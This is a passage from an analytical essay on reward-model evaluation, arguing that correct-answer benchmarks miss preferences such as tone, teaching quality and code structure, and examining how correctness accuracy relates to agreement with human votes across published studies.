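If the second reward model can solve only 20% of the problems, its accuracy on the rest is about 76%. The two models score the same on this test, but the second is much better at judging problems it can't solve. A tester could measure the difference by having each reward model's underlying language model attempt every problem several times, then reporting accuracy separately for the problems it never gets right. The tester would still have to control for style on those problems, since a reward model that can't solve them may be relying on stylistic cues.

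## What do checkable answers leave out?

Suppose a reward model picked the correct response in every checkable pair, without relying on surface cues, and the answer key had no errors. We would still know very little about how it scores warmth, length or tact.

### Two perfect scores and opposite preferences

Let a reward model's score be a weighted sum of the qualities of a response. Correctness, c, is 1 if the response passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. Every other attribute, such as warmth or length, runs from 0 to 1. Each has an attribute weight, which sets how much it counts in the total and can be negative:

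$$r = w_c\,c + w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_n a_n$$

In a checkable pair, the passing response starts with a lead of w_c. The other attributes can shrink that lead, but each differs by at most 1 between the two responses, so the first can take away at most |w_1|, the second at most |w_2|, and so on. The passing response therefore leads by at least

$$w_c - \left(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|\right)$$

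If this number is positive, correctness outweighs all the other attributes combined, so the passing response wins every possible pair. Correctness accuracy is then 100% whatever the other weights are.

Model A weights correctness at 10, warmth at +2 and length at −1. Model B weights them at 10, −2 and +1. Both have a guaranteed lead of 10 − 3 = 7. Here are their scores for four responses to one question.

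| Response | Warmth | Length | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, friendly and short | 0.9 | 0.2 | 11.6 | 8.4 |
| Right, cold and long | 0.2 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Wrong, friendly and short | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Wrong, cold and long | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Both models score every right response above every wrong one, but A ranks the friendly right answer above the cold one and B does the opposite. They rank any two equally correct responses in opposite orders, because B subtracts exactly what A adds. If people agree with A on 70% of such pairs, they agree with B on the other 30%.

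Best-of-N doesn't show the difference either. When some of 32 responses are right, both models always select a right one, so their best-of-K curves are identical and perfect, even though B selects the right response that A ranks lowest.

Real reward models make mistakes, but their scores on the test may still not reveal whether the other weights are positive or negative. If the correctness weight is reduced to 1 in both models, A scores the friendly wrong answer (1.6) above the cold right one (0.6), and B scores the cold wrong answer (0.4) above the friendly right one (−0.6). Each model gets one of these two pairs wrong. If right and wrong responses have the same mix of warmth and length across the test, A and B will make the same number of mistakes and get the same score. The score then depends on the size of the other weights but not on their signs.

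RM-Bench meets that condition by design because its styles are balanced. A reward model that likes elaborate formatting and one that dislikes it equally could get the same overall score. Only their separate results on easy and hard comparisons would show which model has which preference.

### Perceiving a quality and weighing it

Two judges can disagree about which response is better because they notice different things, or because they notice the same things but weigh them differently. Cao and colleagues designed JudgeProfile to separate these causes. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and had 21 LLM judges choose the better response in each pair. In separate calls, they asked each judge which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour, detail and correctness. They asked each attribute question twice, once with the responses in each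 order, which took 182.7 million calls, and kept only the answers that didn't change.

One pair of responses replied to a user who said they were going to watch Christopher Nolan's *Batman Begins* the next day. One response described the film's plot, cast and reception. The other said the plan sounded great and asked about other films. Of the 21 judges, 20 consistently found the first response more informative and 16 consistently found the second warmer, and none consistently held the opposite view on either point. Yet 12 preferred the informative response and nine the warm one, a disagreement that checking the cast list would not have settled. Seven people who rated the same pair all agreed about both attributes and preferred the warm response by five to one, with one abstention.

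Over the full collection, judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. This figure covers 19 judges, because Cao and colleagues excluded two small models that tended to choose whichever response came second. It also counts only the comparisons in which both judges gave a steady answer, about 22% of the total. When "no clear difference" also counted as an answer, the judges agreed slightly less about attributes than about overall winners, after a correction for chance. So when two judges both find a difference, they usually find the same one, but they often disagree about whether there is a difference.

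With all 21 judges included, those who chose different winners agreed on 83.6% of attribute comparisons overall but only 66.0% of those about final-answer correctness. Part of this gap arises because correctness counts for a lot in a judge's choice, so judges who disagree about it are likely to choose different winners. Over all pairs, including those where the judges chose the same winner, agreement about the final answer was 88.1%. An answer key is still useful here, because it settles a point on which judges are often divided. It would not settle the *Batman* pair, where the judges did not dispute the facts.

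To study how each judge weighs attributes, Cao and colleagues fitted weights that predicted its overall choices from its answers about individual attributes. Each judge's weights were nearly the same when fitted to different halves of the data, but the correlation between different judges' weights averaged only 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. When two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and disagreed on none, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. The rate fell to 7.5% when they agreed on at least 40, so some of these disagreements probably came from qualities that the smaller set had missed.

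The weights also show that LLM judges are far from meeting the condition that guarantees a perfect score. Final-answer correctness had nearly four times the weight of an average attribute, more than any other except harmfulness, but with 87 attributes that is less than 5% of the total. The 11 attributes related to correctness, such as logical validity and factual accuracy, together made up only about a fifth. These shares are rough because many of the attributes overlap, but they suggest that other qualities have plenty of room to change a verdict.

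### Is a reward really a weighted sum?

A reward model is a neural network, so it doesn't have to score a response by adding up separate qualities. Warmth might matter only when the user is upset, and brevity only when nothing important is missing. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may combine attributes in such ways. Their weighted sums predicted about 82% of the judges' choices, which makes them a good but incomplete approximation.

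The argument about A and B doesn't depend on the sum, however. Let s be any function of the request and the response that stays between 0 and 1, however complicated its rules. Now define two reward models:

$$r = 2c + s \qquad\text{and}\qquad r' = 2c + (1 - s)$$

Both reward models score a passing response at least 1 higher than a failing one. They rank two equally correct responses in opposite orders, unless s is the same for both responses. So every reward model of this form has a counterpart that reverses its rankings of equally correct responses and gets the same perfect score. Complicated rules make it harder to learn about the rest of a reward model from checkable questions. For example, a tester who had somehow measured the weight given to warmth on maths problems couldn't assume that it was the same for letters of condolence.

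A better objection is that nobody would build the reversed twin, since the votes that teach a reward model to recognise right answers may also teach it what people like. Only measurements can show how often that happens, but some evidence suggests that ordinary training leaves room for reward models to differ. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on the first RewardBench's leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the other to versions of "Freedom".

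The first was built on Google's Gemma and the second on Meta's Llama. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found the same division using 54 prompts and lists of words that psychologists had already sorted. When the question asked for something good, reward models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, and those built on Llama ranked words about achievement and independence higher. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. A test of maths and code can't detect this kind of difference. These models aren't exact counterparts of A and B, though, because nobody matched them on correctness accuracy. The difference was also moderate, and few users want a one-word answer.

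### What a correct answer can lack

The most obvious omission is helpfulness. A pupil who is stuck on a sum can read a correct solution and still be unable to do the next one. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) used 482 replies from novice tutors to pupils who had made a mistake, each paired with a rewrite by an expert teacher. Novices tended to give the answer away, while experts gave a hint or asked a question. InternLM2-7B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which had both done well on the first RewardBench, scored the expert's version higher only slightly more often than chance. A small reward model that the researchers trained on examples of good teaching scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time.

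On pairs like these, an answer-matching verifier would fail the expert, because a hint contains no final answer, and pass the novice.

Macina and colleagues also compared language models' ability to solve school maths problems with their ability to teach. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 88% of the problems, but the reward model scored its replies above a teacher's only 6% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B solved 60%, and its replies beat the teacher's 64% of the time. The two abilities can go together, since LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a Google model specialised for tutoring, solved 94% and had the same 64% win rate. These win rates may overstate the teaching ability of models that ask a lot of questions, because the researchers trained the reward model to favour questions and hints. They also don't show whether pupils learned anything. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors,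 warns that an LLM judge's verdict and a later assessment by people are not interchangeable evidence.

A verifier also doesn't measure tone. Suppose a patient pastes in a biopsy report and asks what it means. Two responses correctly say that it shows cancer. The first stops there, and the second explains what usually happens next and suggests questions for the doctor. A verifier that compares the diagnosis with a reference passes both. Model B, with its negative weight on warmth, might well score the first higher.

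A reward model should not necessarily always favour sympathy, because people sometimes prefer a joke. A visitor to Chatbot Arena wrote that all their lamps had been stolen in the night, leaving them looking glum and gloomy, and asked for a guess at how they felt. The visitor voted for a response that made a pun on "de-lighted" over one that offered condolences and recommended calling the police. The seven people in Cao and colleagues' study all found the pun funnier and the other response more empathetic, but they preferred the empathetic one by four to two.

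The raters made the opposite mistake with another visitor, who asked whether 1 + 1 was 11. One response played along with the joke while noting that the answer is 2, and the other simply corrected the sum. The raters preferred the playful response four to one, but the visitor had voted for the correction. Both responses gave the right answer, so the answer key could not have shown which one the visitor wanted.

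Sometimes the asker wants two qualities that a single response can't fully provide. Another Arena visitor wanted to tell a partner company that their side would like to write the first draft of a contract. One response was a long, warm email that gave reasons, and the other was a few direct sentences. The LLM judges preferred the long one by 15 to 6, the human raters preferred the short one by 4 to 3, and the visitor had voted for the short one. Candour and kindness can conflict in the same way. Someone asks whether their first novel is ready to send to agents, and it isn't. A blunt response and a gentle one could both be entirely true, but a blunt list of faults would suit a writer who plans to submit the novel tomorrow and might make a nervous beginner give up.

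No fixed weight can get all of these cases right. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for a general pattern in 10,794 Arena comparisons, using creative or practical requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy. They had GPT-4o suggest standards by which someone might prefer each response, then compared the standards that favoured winners with those that favoured losers. Automatic grouping could not separate the two sets. Some users wanted detail and others wanted a short, direct answer, so a standard that favoured the winner in one comparison favoured the loser in another.

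In programming, unit tests often don't measure how easily someone else can work with the code later. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) describes a task in which an AI agent has to extend a small addition function, used throughout a project, to new types of number in three steps. Of 23 agent configurations, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. Their code passed every unit test but failed a check on its structure, because anyone who later changed how the function works would have to change every copy.

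Neither a passed test nor a program's length is a dependable guide to whether the next programmer will understand the code. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) compared test results with a combined quality score for 340 programs, written by four language models for 85 short C# tasks, and found a correlation of only 0.075. With that many programs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.18. Tasks this short also leave little room for bad design, so the result may not carry over to large projects. On a different benchmark, however, *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found that passing programs were longer on average and had somewhat more comments. In PPE's programming pairs, by contrast, the working program is usually the shorter one.

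Programmers don't fully agree on what good code looks like. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes Martin Fowler and Kent Beck, who write that "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition" about code that needs restructuring. It also cites a study of code readability, which reports that people agree significantly, but not overwhelmingly, about which code is readable.

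A response can correctly answer a question that the user didn't mean to ask. Suppose someone requests Python code that returns the last three characters of a file name. They probably want the file extension, but the code will return "jpg" for "holiday.jpg" and "peg" for "holiday.jpeg". Unit tests based on the literal request would pass this code and fail code that returns the full extension, even though the user would probably prefer the full extension. The best response might give the requested code and mention the problem, but the verifier would give no credit for the warning.

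### Requests that never reach the test

All of these omissions concern prompts that could appear in a test with an answer key. A tester could fix some of them by collecting several correct responses to each prompt and asking people which they prefer. That wouldn't help with the kinds of prompt that the test leaves out.

The questions in the correctness part of PPE are all in English. Frick and colleagues also include human votes in PPE on requests in more than 121 languages, and about 45% of those requests are not in English. The benchmark questions also stand alone, while many real requests come in the middle of a conversation. Conversation length can affect results considerably. In the tutoring study by Macina and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B's win rate against teachers fell from 64% to 45% when the conversations were longer.

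Requests without a single right answer are the largest group. Jia and colleagues had two annotators check a sample of 50 from their collection, and both responses were acceptable in over 92% of cases. Users still chose a winner in 78.8% of the full collection. When both responses are acceptable, users must be choosing almost entirely for reasons other than basic acceptability.

Some requests are best met with a clarifying question. If someone asks whether they can drink alcohol with their tablets and doesn't name the medicine, a good response asks which tablets they are. A benchmark of questions with known answers would normally exclude this prompt, because no reference answer would be right for every medicine. If the prompt were included with a reference answer for one medicine, the verifier would fail the response that asked and pass a lucky guess. A reward model could score very well on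 answerable questions and still rate a confident guess above a clarifying question.

Refusals raise a similar problem, as with the tattoo gun in RewardBench 2. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to care for themselves after having a tooth out. One response recommends flossing and avoiding a dry mouth, and the other says only to see a doctor or nurse. The LLM judges preferred the referral by 13 to 8, while the human raters preferred the advice by 4 to 2. A dentist could check the advice, but that would only partly settle which response is better. The referral contains no mistake, and whether it is too cautious depends on the risk and on how easily the user can reach a dentist.

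### Do people always prefer the correct response?

The case for checkable pairs depends on the premise that people want the correct response above all else. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) partly tested this premise in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*. They showed 49 professional programmers short Python tasks, each with a program written by a language model and a correct reference solution. The programmers rated how useful the model's program would be as a starting point.

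The programmers rated 75 of the 77 programs that passed the unit tests as at least somewhat useful. They gave the same rating to 90 of the 213 that failed, or 42%. One failing program, which counted even and odd digits, needed only a short fix. The usefulness ratings followed the effort needed to fix a program (a correlation of 0.94) more closely than its perceived accuracy (0.87).

The 42% is not a typical rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many tasks on which a program could fail its tests while closely resembling the correct solution. The programmers also rated one program at a time, so the study doesn't show that they would choose a failing program over a passing one. They would probably do so rarely, since they rated almost every passing program as useful. A near miss is also less useful to someone who has an agent write and run code without reading it. For code, then,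 the premise usually holds, but it leaves out part of what people value. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 language models and found that correctness combined with how well models followed instructions about matters other than function predicted human preferences much better than either alone.

The premise is weaker where a false statement is part of what the user wants. In another of Cao and colleagues' examples, a user greets the chatbot as Obi-Wan Kenobi, a character from *Star Wars*. In one response, the chatbot says it is an artificial intelligence, not Obi-Wan. In the other, it says it is Obi-Wan and asks what brings the user to this planet. Twelve of the 21 LLM judges preferred the first response. All six people who chose a winner preferred the second, even though its main claim is false. If playing the part counts as the correct response in a game, then "correct" means what the user wanted,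 and no answer key records that.

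## Do reward models that pick correct answers also agree with people?

In principle, a reward model could pick every correct answer and still rank equally correct responses in the opposite order from people. Published results differ widely on how closely correctness accuracy and preference accuracy are related in existing reward models. Among models that share one training recipe, the two accuracies rise almost together. Among models from different developers, the link is much weaker. On creative writing, some models that are fairly good at detecting wrong answers do little better than chance at picking the response people prefer.

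### One recipe or many

PPE suits this comparison because one part uses verifiers' labels and another uses Chatbot Arena votes. Liu and colleagues, the team behind the Skywork reward models, report results on both parts for eight older open models and the eight models in their own V2 series. The table orders each group by correctness accuracy.

| Older model | Correctness | Preference | Skywork-Reward-V2 model | Correctness | Preference |
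|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 60.6 | Llama-3.2-1B | 67.4 | 66.6 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 61.9 | 63.6 | Qwen3-0.6B | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 62.5 | 62.2 | Qwen3-1.7B | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63.0 | 61.0 | Llama-3.2-3B | 72.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 63.2 | 64.2 | Qwen3-4B | 74.7 | 69.5 |
| LDL-Gemma-2-27B | 63.9 | 62.4 | Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 70.6 |
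| OffsetBias-8B | 64.1 | 59.2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4 | 77.3 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 64.4 | 64.2 | Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 87.2 | 79.8 |

The correlations below are calculated from the published scores, not taken from the paper. A correlation r of 1 means that scores on two tests rise together along a straight line, 0 means that they have no linear trend, and −1 means that one score falls along a straight line as the other rises. The correlation is 0.99 for the V2 models and 0.15 for the older models.

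Both figures are uncertain because eight models are very few. The older ones also all have nearly the same correctness accuracy, between 60.6% and 64.4%, which makes any link harder to see. If these eight were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Liu and colleagues also give scores for a longer list of 24 older models, for which r is 0.58. It falls to 0.24 without the two models with the lowest correctness accuracy, which also did badly on the votes.

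The V2 correlation is more robust. The two models built on Llama 3.1 8B score far higher than the rest on both parts, which could produce a high correlation by itself, but r is still 0.94 across the other six.

The difference between the groups makes sense if we split each model's results into two quantities. Put both accuracies on a common scale. Let g be the average of a model's correctness score C and preference score P, and let t be half the difference between them, so that C = g + t and P = g − t. Then g measures how good the model is overall, and t measures its tilt towards correctness. The correlation depends only on how much each quantity varies from model to model:

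$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g) - \mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(t)}$$

Overall quality varies about 200 times as much as tilt when r is 0.99, but only about 1.35 times as much when r is 0.15.

Tilt is nearly constant across the V2 models because they were trained in similar ways. All eight used the same training objective and the same 26 million pairs, though one also used pairs whose labels the researchers had reversed because they looked wrong. The models differ mainly in the underlying language model, and a better one helps with both kinds of judgment. The developers of the older models each chose their own data, and sometimes their own way of computing a score, so tilt could vary more. The clearest example is OffsetBias-8B, which was trained on data meant to remove biases. It has the second-highest correctness accuracy among the older eight but the lowest preference accuracy.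 Chatbot Arena's voters tend to choose longer responses, so a reward model that has learned to ignore length may agree with them less often.

Pooling the two groups would hide all this. Across all 16 models, r is 0.97, mainly because every V2 model scores higher than every older model on both parts. Despite this high correlation, correctness accuracy is not a good way to choose between two older models.

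Some of the link also arises because the two measurements overlap. When a visitor to Chatbot Arena asks a factual question and votes for the correct response, a reward model that recognises correct answers will also predict that vote. This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole pattern among the V2 models, whose preference accuracy rises by about 7 points for every 10 points of correctness accuracy. If better detection of wrong answers were the only cause, about seven in ten votes would have to depend on correctness, which seems far too many for a site where people also ask for jokes, emails and advice.

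The V2 training data probably explain the rest. For each pair that people checked, annotators had guidelines for that request and a description of the qualities the user would probably want. They looked up facts with a search engine and had code run to see whether it worked. A reward model could therefore learn about both facts and taste from the same labels. However, Liu and colleagues classified about three quarters of the pairs as objective and only 4.1% as creative writing.

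The gap between the reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B is harder to explain. They are about the same size and used the same data, but the Llama one matched 77.3% of the votes and the Qwen one 70.6%. Leaked test material could produce such a gap, but Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They then searched both prompts and responses for overlaps as short as five words and found no further leaks. Still, the Llama model's lead is much smaller on another set of Arena votes, discussed below.

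RewardBench 2 scores correlate even less with the votes than scores on PPE's correctness part do. Across the 24 older models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and preference accuracy on PPE is 0.04. QRM-Gemma-2-27B ties for the best RewardBench 2 score in the group, 76.7, but matched only 52.3% of the votes, the worst result. Starling-RM-34B has the second-lowest RewardBench 2 score, 45.5, but matched 62.8%. The correlation rises to 0.31 without QRM-Gemma-2-27B. That model also did badly on PPE's correctness part, so its results conflict even between two tests that both mostly use right and wrong answers. RewardBench 2 also covers safety and other subjects, which may further weaken the correlation with the votes.

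### Strong solvers as judges

LLM judges vary much more in ability than the older reward models do, which makes it easier to detect a link between picking correct answers and agreeing with people. Cao and colleagues' JudgeProfile study reports how often each of 21 judges matched the labels in 17 datasets. The table shows seven of the judges on five of the datasets. The JudgeBench and PPE correctness columns use labels based on correct answers, and the other three use human votes.

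| Judge | JudgeBench | PPE correctness | Arena-Expert votes | PPE votes | MT-Bench votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5 | 80.9 | 59.0 | 69.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 | 79.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.7 | 75.8 | 63.7 | 66.2 | 51.3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 81.2 | 76.4 | 61.2 | 64.9 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4 | 63.0 | 61.9 | 66.7 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66.9 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 66.9 | 73.6 |
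| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.1 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 48.9 | 46.6 |

Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are both open models from 2026. Kimi-K3 scores 22 points higher on JudgeBench, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 3 points higher on Arena-Expert, a set of human votes from the Arena site. The JudgeBench gap is 34 pairs out of the 154 used here, which is far too large to be chance. The Arena-Expert gap is 13 pairs out of 449, which could easily be chance. So there is strong evidence that Kimi-K3 is better at picking correct answers, but no good evidence that either model agrees with the voters more.

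Across all 21 judges, scores on JudgeBench and Arena-Expert are correlated (r = 0.75), but much of that correlation comes from the weakest judges. Three small models score close to 50% on both tests, presumably because they often can't follow either kind of comparison. Without them, r is 0.55. Among the ten judges that score above 80% on JudgeBench, it is only 0.16.

The low correlation among the strongest judges may mean only that the test is too small to rank them. With 449 pairs, chance alone would make ten equally good judges differ by about as much as these ten do on Arena-Expert, or slightly less because they all judged the same pairs. We therefore can't conclude from these data that correctness stops mattering once a judge is good enough.

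The two parts of PPE have larger test sets, 627 and 1,000 pairs, and give a similar result. The correlation between them is 0.73 for all 21 judges and 0.57 without the same three small ones. There are exceptions here too. For example, Muse-Glimmer-30B scores almost 20 points higher than Gemma-3-27B on correctness but 2 points lower on the votes.

Votes on MT-Bench, an older set of test conversations, don't follow the pattern. The correlation with JudgeBench is −0.12, and it drops to −0.37 without Qwen3.5-0.8B, which does badly on everything. Qwen3.5-397B, one of the best judges of hard problems, matched barely half of these votes. This test set has 783 pairs, so the differences are too large to be due to chance.

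Part of the reason may be that the judges were allowed to call a tie, whereas every label in the test has a winner. A tie presumably counts as a miss, so a cautious judge that calls two good responses equal would do worse than one that guesses and is right half the time. That would also explain how Qwen3.5-4B matched only 33.7% of the labels on a set of summaries, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

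The judges' weights seem to matter as well. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons but fitted new weights to them, using about 2,300 of the MT-Bench votes. The judges' average accuracy on other votes from the same set rose from 62.1% to 78.5%. So the judges had mostly noticed what these voters cared about, but had weighted it wrongly or had declined to choose. On Arena-Expert, the same procedure raised the average only from 59.6% to 60.2%. Either those votes depend on something that the 87 attributes don't capture, or the voters disagree with each other too much for any set of weights to help.

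### How high can preference accuracy go?

A verifier gives a response the same label every time, so a perfect reward model could reach 100% on correctly labelled pairs. People can vote differently on the same pair, which limits how many votes a reward model can match. Suppose 70% of people would choose response A over response B. A reward model will match 70% of their votes if it scores A higher and 30% if it scores B higher. It can't match more than 70% because the request and the two responses don't show which people would choose B.

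For a whole test, the ceiling is the average size of the majority. If a share p of people would choose A in a given pair, then

$$\text{ceiling} = \text{average of } \max(p,\ 1-p)$$

Testers rarely know p, because most datasets have one vote per pair. They sometimes know how often two people agree, but a reward model can match people's votes more often than that. For the pair above, two people agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a good reward model can match 70% of the votes by always siding with the majority. A second person matches fewer because they sometimes side with the minority.

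If g now stands for the average rate of agreement between two people, the ceiling must lie within these limits:

$$g \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2g - 1}}{2}$$

The upper limit applies if every pair divides people in the same proportion. The lower limit applies if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the others. For example, if people are unanimous about 40% of pairs and evenly split on the other 60%, two people agree 70% of the time, and the ceiling is also 70%.

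| How often two people agree | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 75% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |

The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time, so the highest accuracy a reward model could reach in predicting their votes was between 73% and 84%. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models reached 72.4%, which may have been close to that maximum or about 12 points below it. The seven people in Cao and colleagues' study agreed 62.1% of the time about which response was better overall. Most of the study's 23 pairs were chosen because LLM judges had disagreed about them, so this figure is lower than it would be for ordinary requests.

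The ceiling also depends on how the tester makes the labels. If five people vote on each pair and the majority decides the label, a pair on which people split 70–30 gets the more popular label 84% of the time, so the ceiling rises from 70% to 84%. Preference accuracies from single-vote and majority-label datasets therefore can't be compared directly. A reward model can also exceed the ceiling if its input contains information about the voter. Chatbot Arena provides a little, since the visitor who votes also wrote the request. People who type hurried, abbreviated questions may, as a group, prefer shorter answers than people who write three careful paragraphs.

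A low ceiling makes reward models look more alike than they are. Let m be the share of pairs in which the reward model sides with the majority, and suppose the majority is always p. Then

$$\text{preference accuracy} = (1 - p) + (2p - 1)\,m$$

With p at 70%, a reward model that agrees with the majority in 75% of pairs scores 60%, and one that agrees in 95% scores 68%. A 20-point difference in agreement with the majority therefore becomes an 8-point difference in the results. This doesn't by itself weaken a correlation, because it shrinks every gap in the same proportion, but it makes the gaps harder to distinguish from noise in a small test.

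### Everyday requests

Jia and colleagues looked at votes where correctness should matter least. They built DailyBench, a set of 522 requests for ranking chatbots, from their collection of creative and practical Arena requests. They also held out some of the voted pairs to test seven reward models.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Everyday votes |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 68.7 |
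| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 68.2 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 64.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 59.0 | 62.3 |

(The last column is the average over two test sets, one with topics that were kept out of training and one with kinds of criteria that were.)

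Across all seven models, scores on RewardBench 2 and on these votes have a correlation of 0.82, and the three V2 models lead on both measures. Among the other four the correlation is −0.28, although their scores on the votes are so close that their order may be chance. The results on PPE are much the same, with a strong link where one recipe stands apart from the rest and no clear link among the others. Jia and colleagues describe the seven models as comparable on the votes despite large differences on RewardBench 2, which is more one-sided than their full results. Their clearest example is the last model in the table, which is 12.8 points behind Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 on RewardBench 2 but level with it on the votes.

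"Comparable" may also understate the differences. If 70% of people favoured the more popular response in every pair, a model with a preference accuracy of 60.0% would pick that response 75% of the time, and one with 68.7% would pick it 97% of the time. Jia and colleagues connect the fact that no model passed 70% with earlier findings that people agree with one another 70% to 80% of the time. However, those rates would allow a ceiling on accuracy anywhere between 70% and 89%, so the best model could still have room to improve.

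The V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B leads the one built on Qwen3-8B by 1.8 points here, compared with 6.7 points on PPE's votes. The Llama model is better at identifying correct answers, which would have helped it on technical questions. The everyday requests leave those out, and that may fully explain the smaller lead. The Llama model might also have learned something specific to PPE's votes that doesn't carry over to other votes.

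On these requests, the reward models seem to lack information about what the particular person wanted. Jia and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B as an LLM judge. On new topics, it matched the visitor's choice 59.5% of the time. When they added a statement of the visitor's likely criteria, such as a preference for concise responses, it matched 86.2% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached 95.7% with the same kind of statement. When given criteria that favoured the losing response, GPT-4.1 picked that response 89.3% of the time, so the same judge could pick either response depending on the criteria it was given.

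The improvement is partly artificial. GPT-4o saw both responses when it wrote the criteria, so they can reveal the answer in a way that a real user's stated wishes would not. But without the criteria, training on the visitors' votes made little difference. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 64.6% on new topics and fell from 65.1% to 62.3% on new kinds of criteria.

Agreement with annotators' labels seems to fall more for LLM judges than for people when neither response in a pair is objectively better. Liu and colleagues compared new judgments with the labels that their annotators had checked most carefully. People working without AI tools matched 81% of the labels on objective pairs and 76% on subjective ones, a drop of 5 points. LLM judges working alone matched 75% and 63%, a drop of 12 points. The subjective figures are probably too high for subjective requests in general, because the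 annotators prioritized clear-cut pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide.

### Writing with the errors removed

Even on everyday requests, one response may contain a mistake that the other avoids. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove all such differences in correctness. Its test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of responses in English and 600 in Chinese, covering 51 kinds of writing from eulogies to marketing emails. One request, which has no correct answer for a verifier to check, asks for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator that no longer cools and now serves as a cupboard.

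Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every request. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual problems or failure to follow the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same one and the scores differed by at least one point.

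Four ordinary reward models, which output a single number, averaged 52.7% on these pairs, and fourteen LLM judges averaged about 54%. The leading models on *RewardBench* score around 95%, and *Beyond Correctness* concludes from this contrast that reward models mostly learn to detect errors. It also reports that generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose, reach 81.8%, and suggests that such reasoning may be necessary for judging creative work.

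The paper's tables support a weaker version of both claims. The 81.8% is the score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the three generative models averaged 64.6% over both languages. One of the other two, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, scored 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese, which is no better than the best ordinary reward model. Written reasoning didn't reliably help the LLM judges either. OpenAI's o3 matched only 48.1% of the English labels and 42.0% of the Chinese ones, and the second figure is too low to be explained by chance.

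The 52.7% average has problems too. Two very different reward models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English scores in all eight groups of genres, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. Leaving out both sets of scores would raise the average to 54.7%. More importantly, the average hides how well RM-Mistral-7B did. It picked the annotators' favourite in 62.6% of the English pairs, or about 751 out of 1,200, whereas guessing would get about 600 and hardly ever more than 650. So a reward model that outputs a single number can learn something about good writing, although this one didn't learn much.

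Some of the most extreme figures come from very few pairs. *Beyond Correctness* reports that the accuracy of individual models ranges from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres. Both extremes are for Chinese poetry, where nearly every score in the tables is a multiple of one eleventh. There were evidently only 11 pairs of Chinese poems, of which the lowest-scoring model got two right and the highest-scoring model got nine. With so few pairs, a model that guessed could easily score well above or below 50%.

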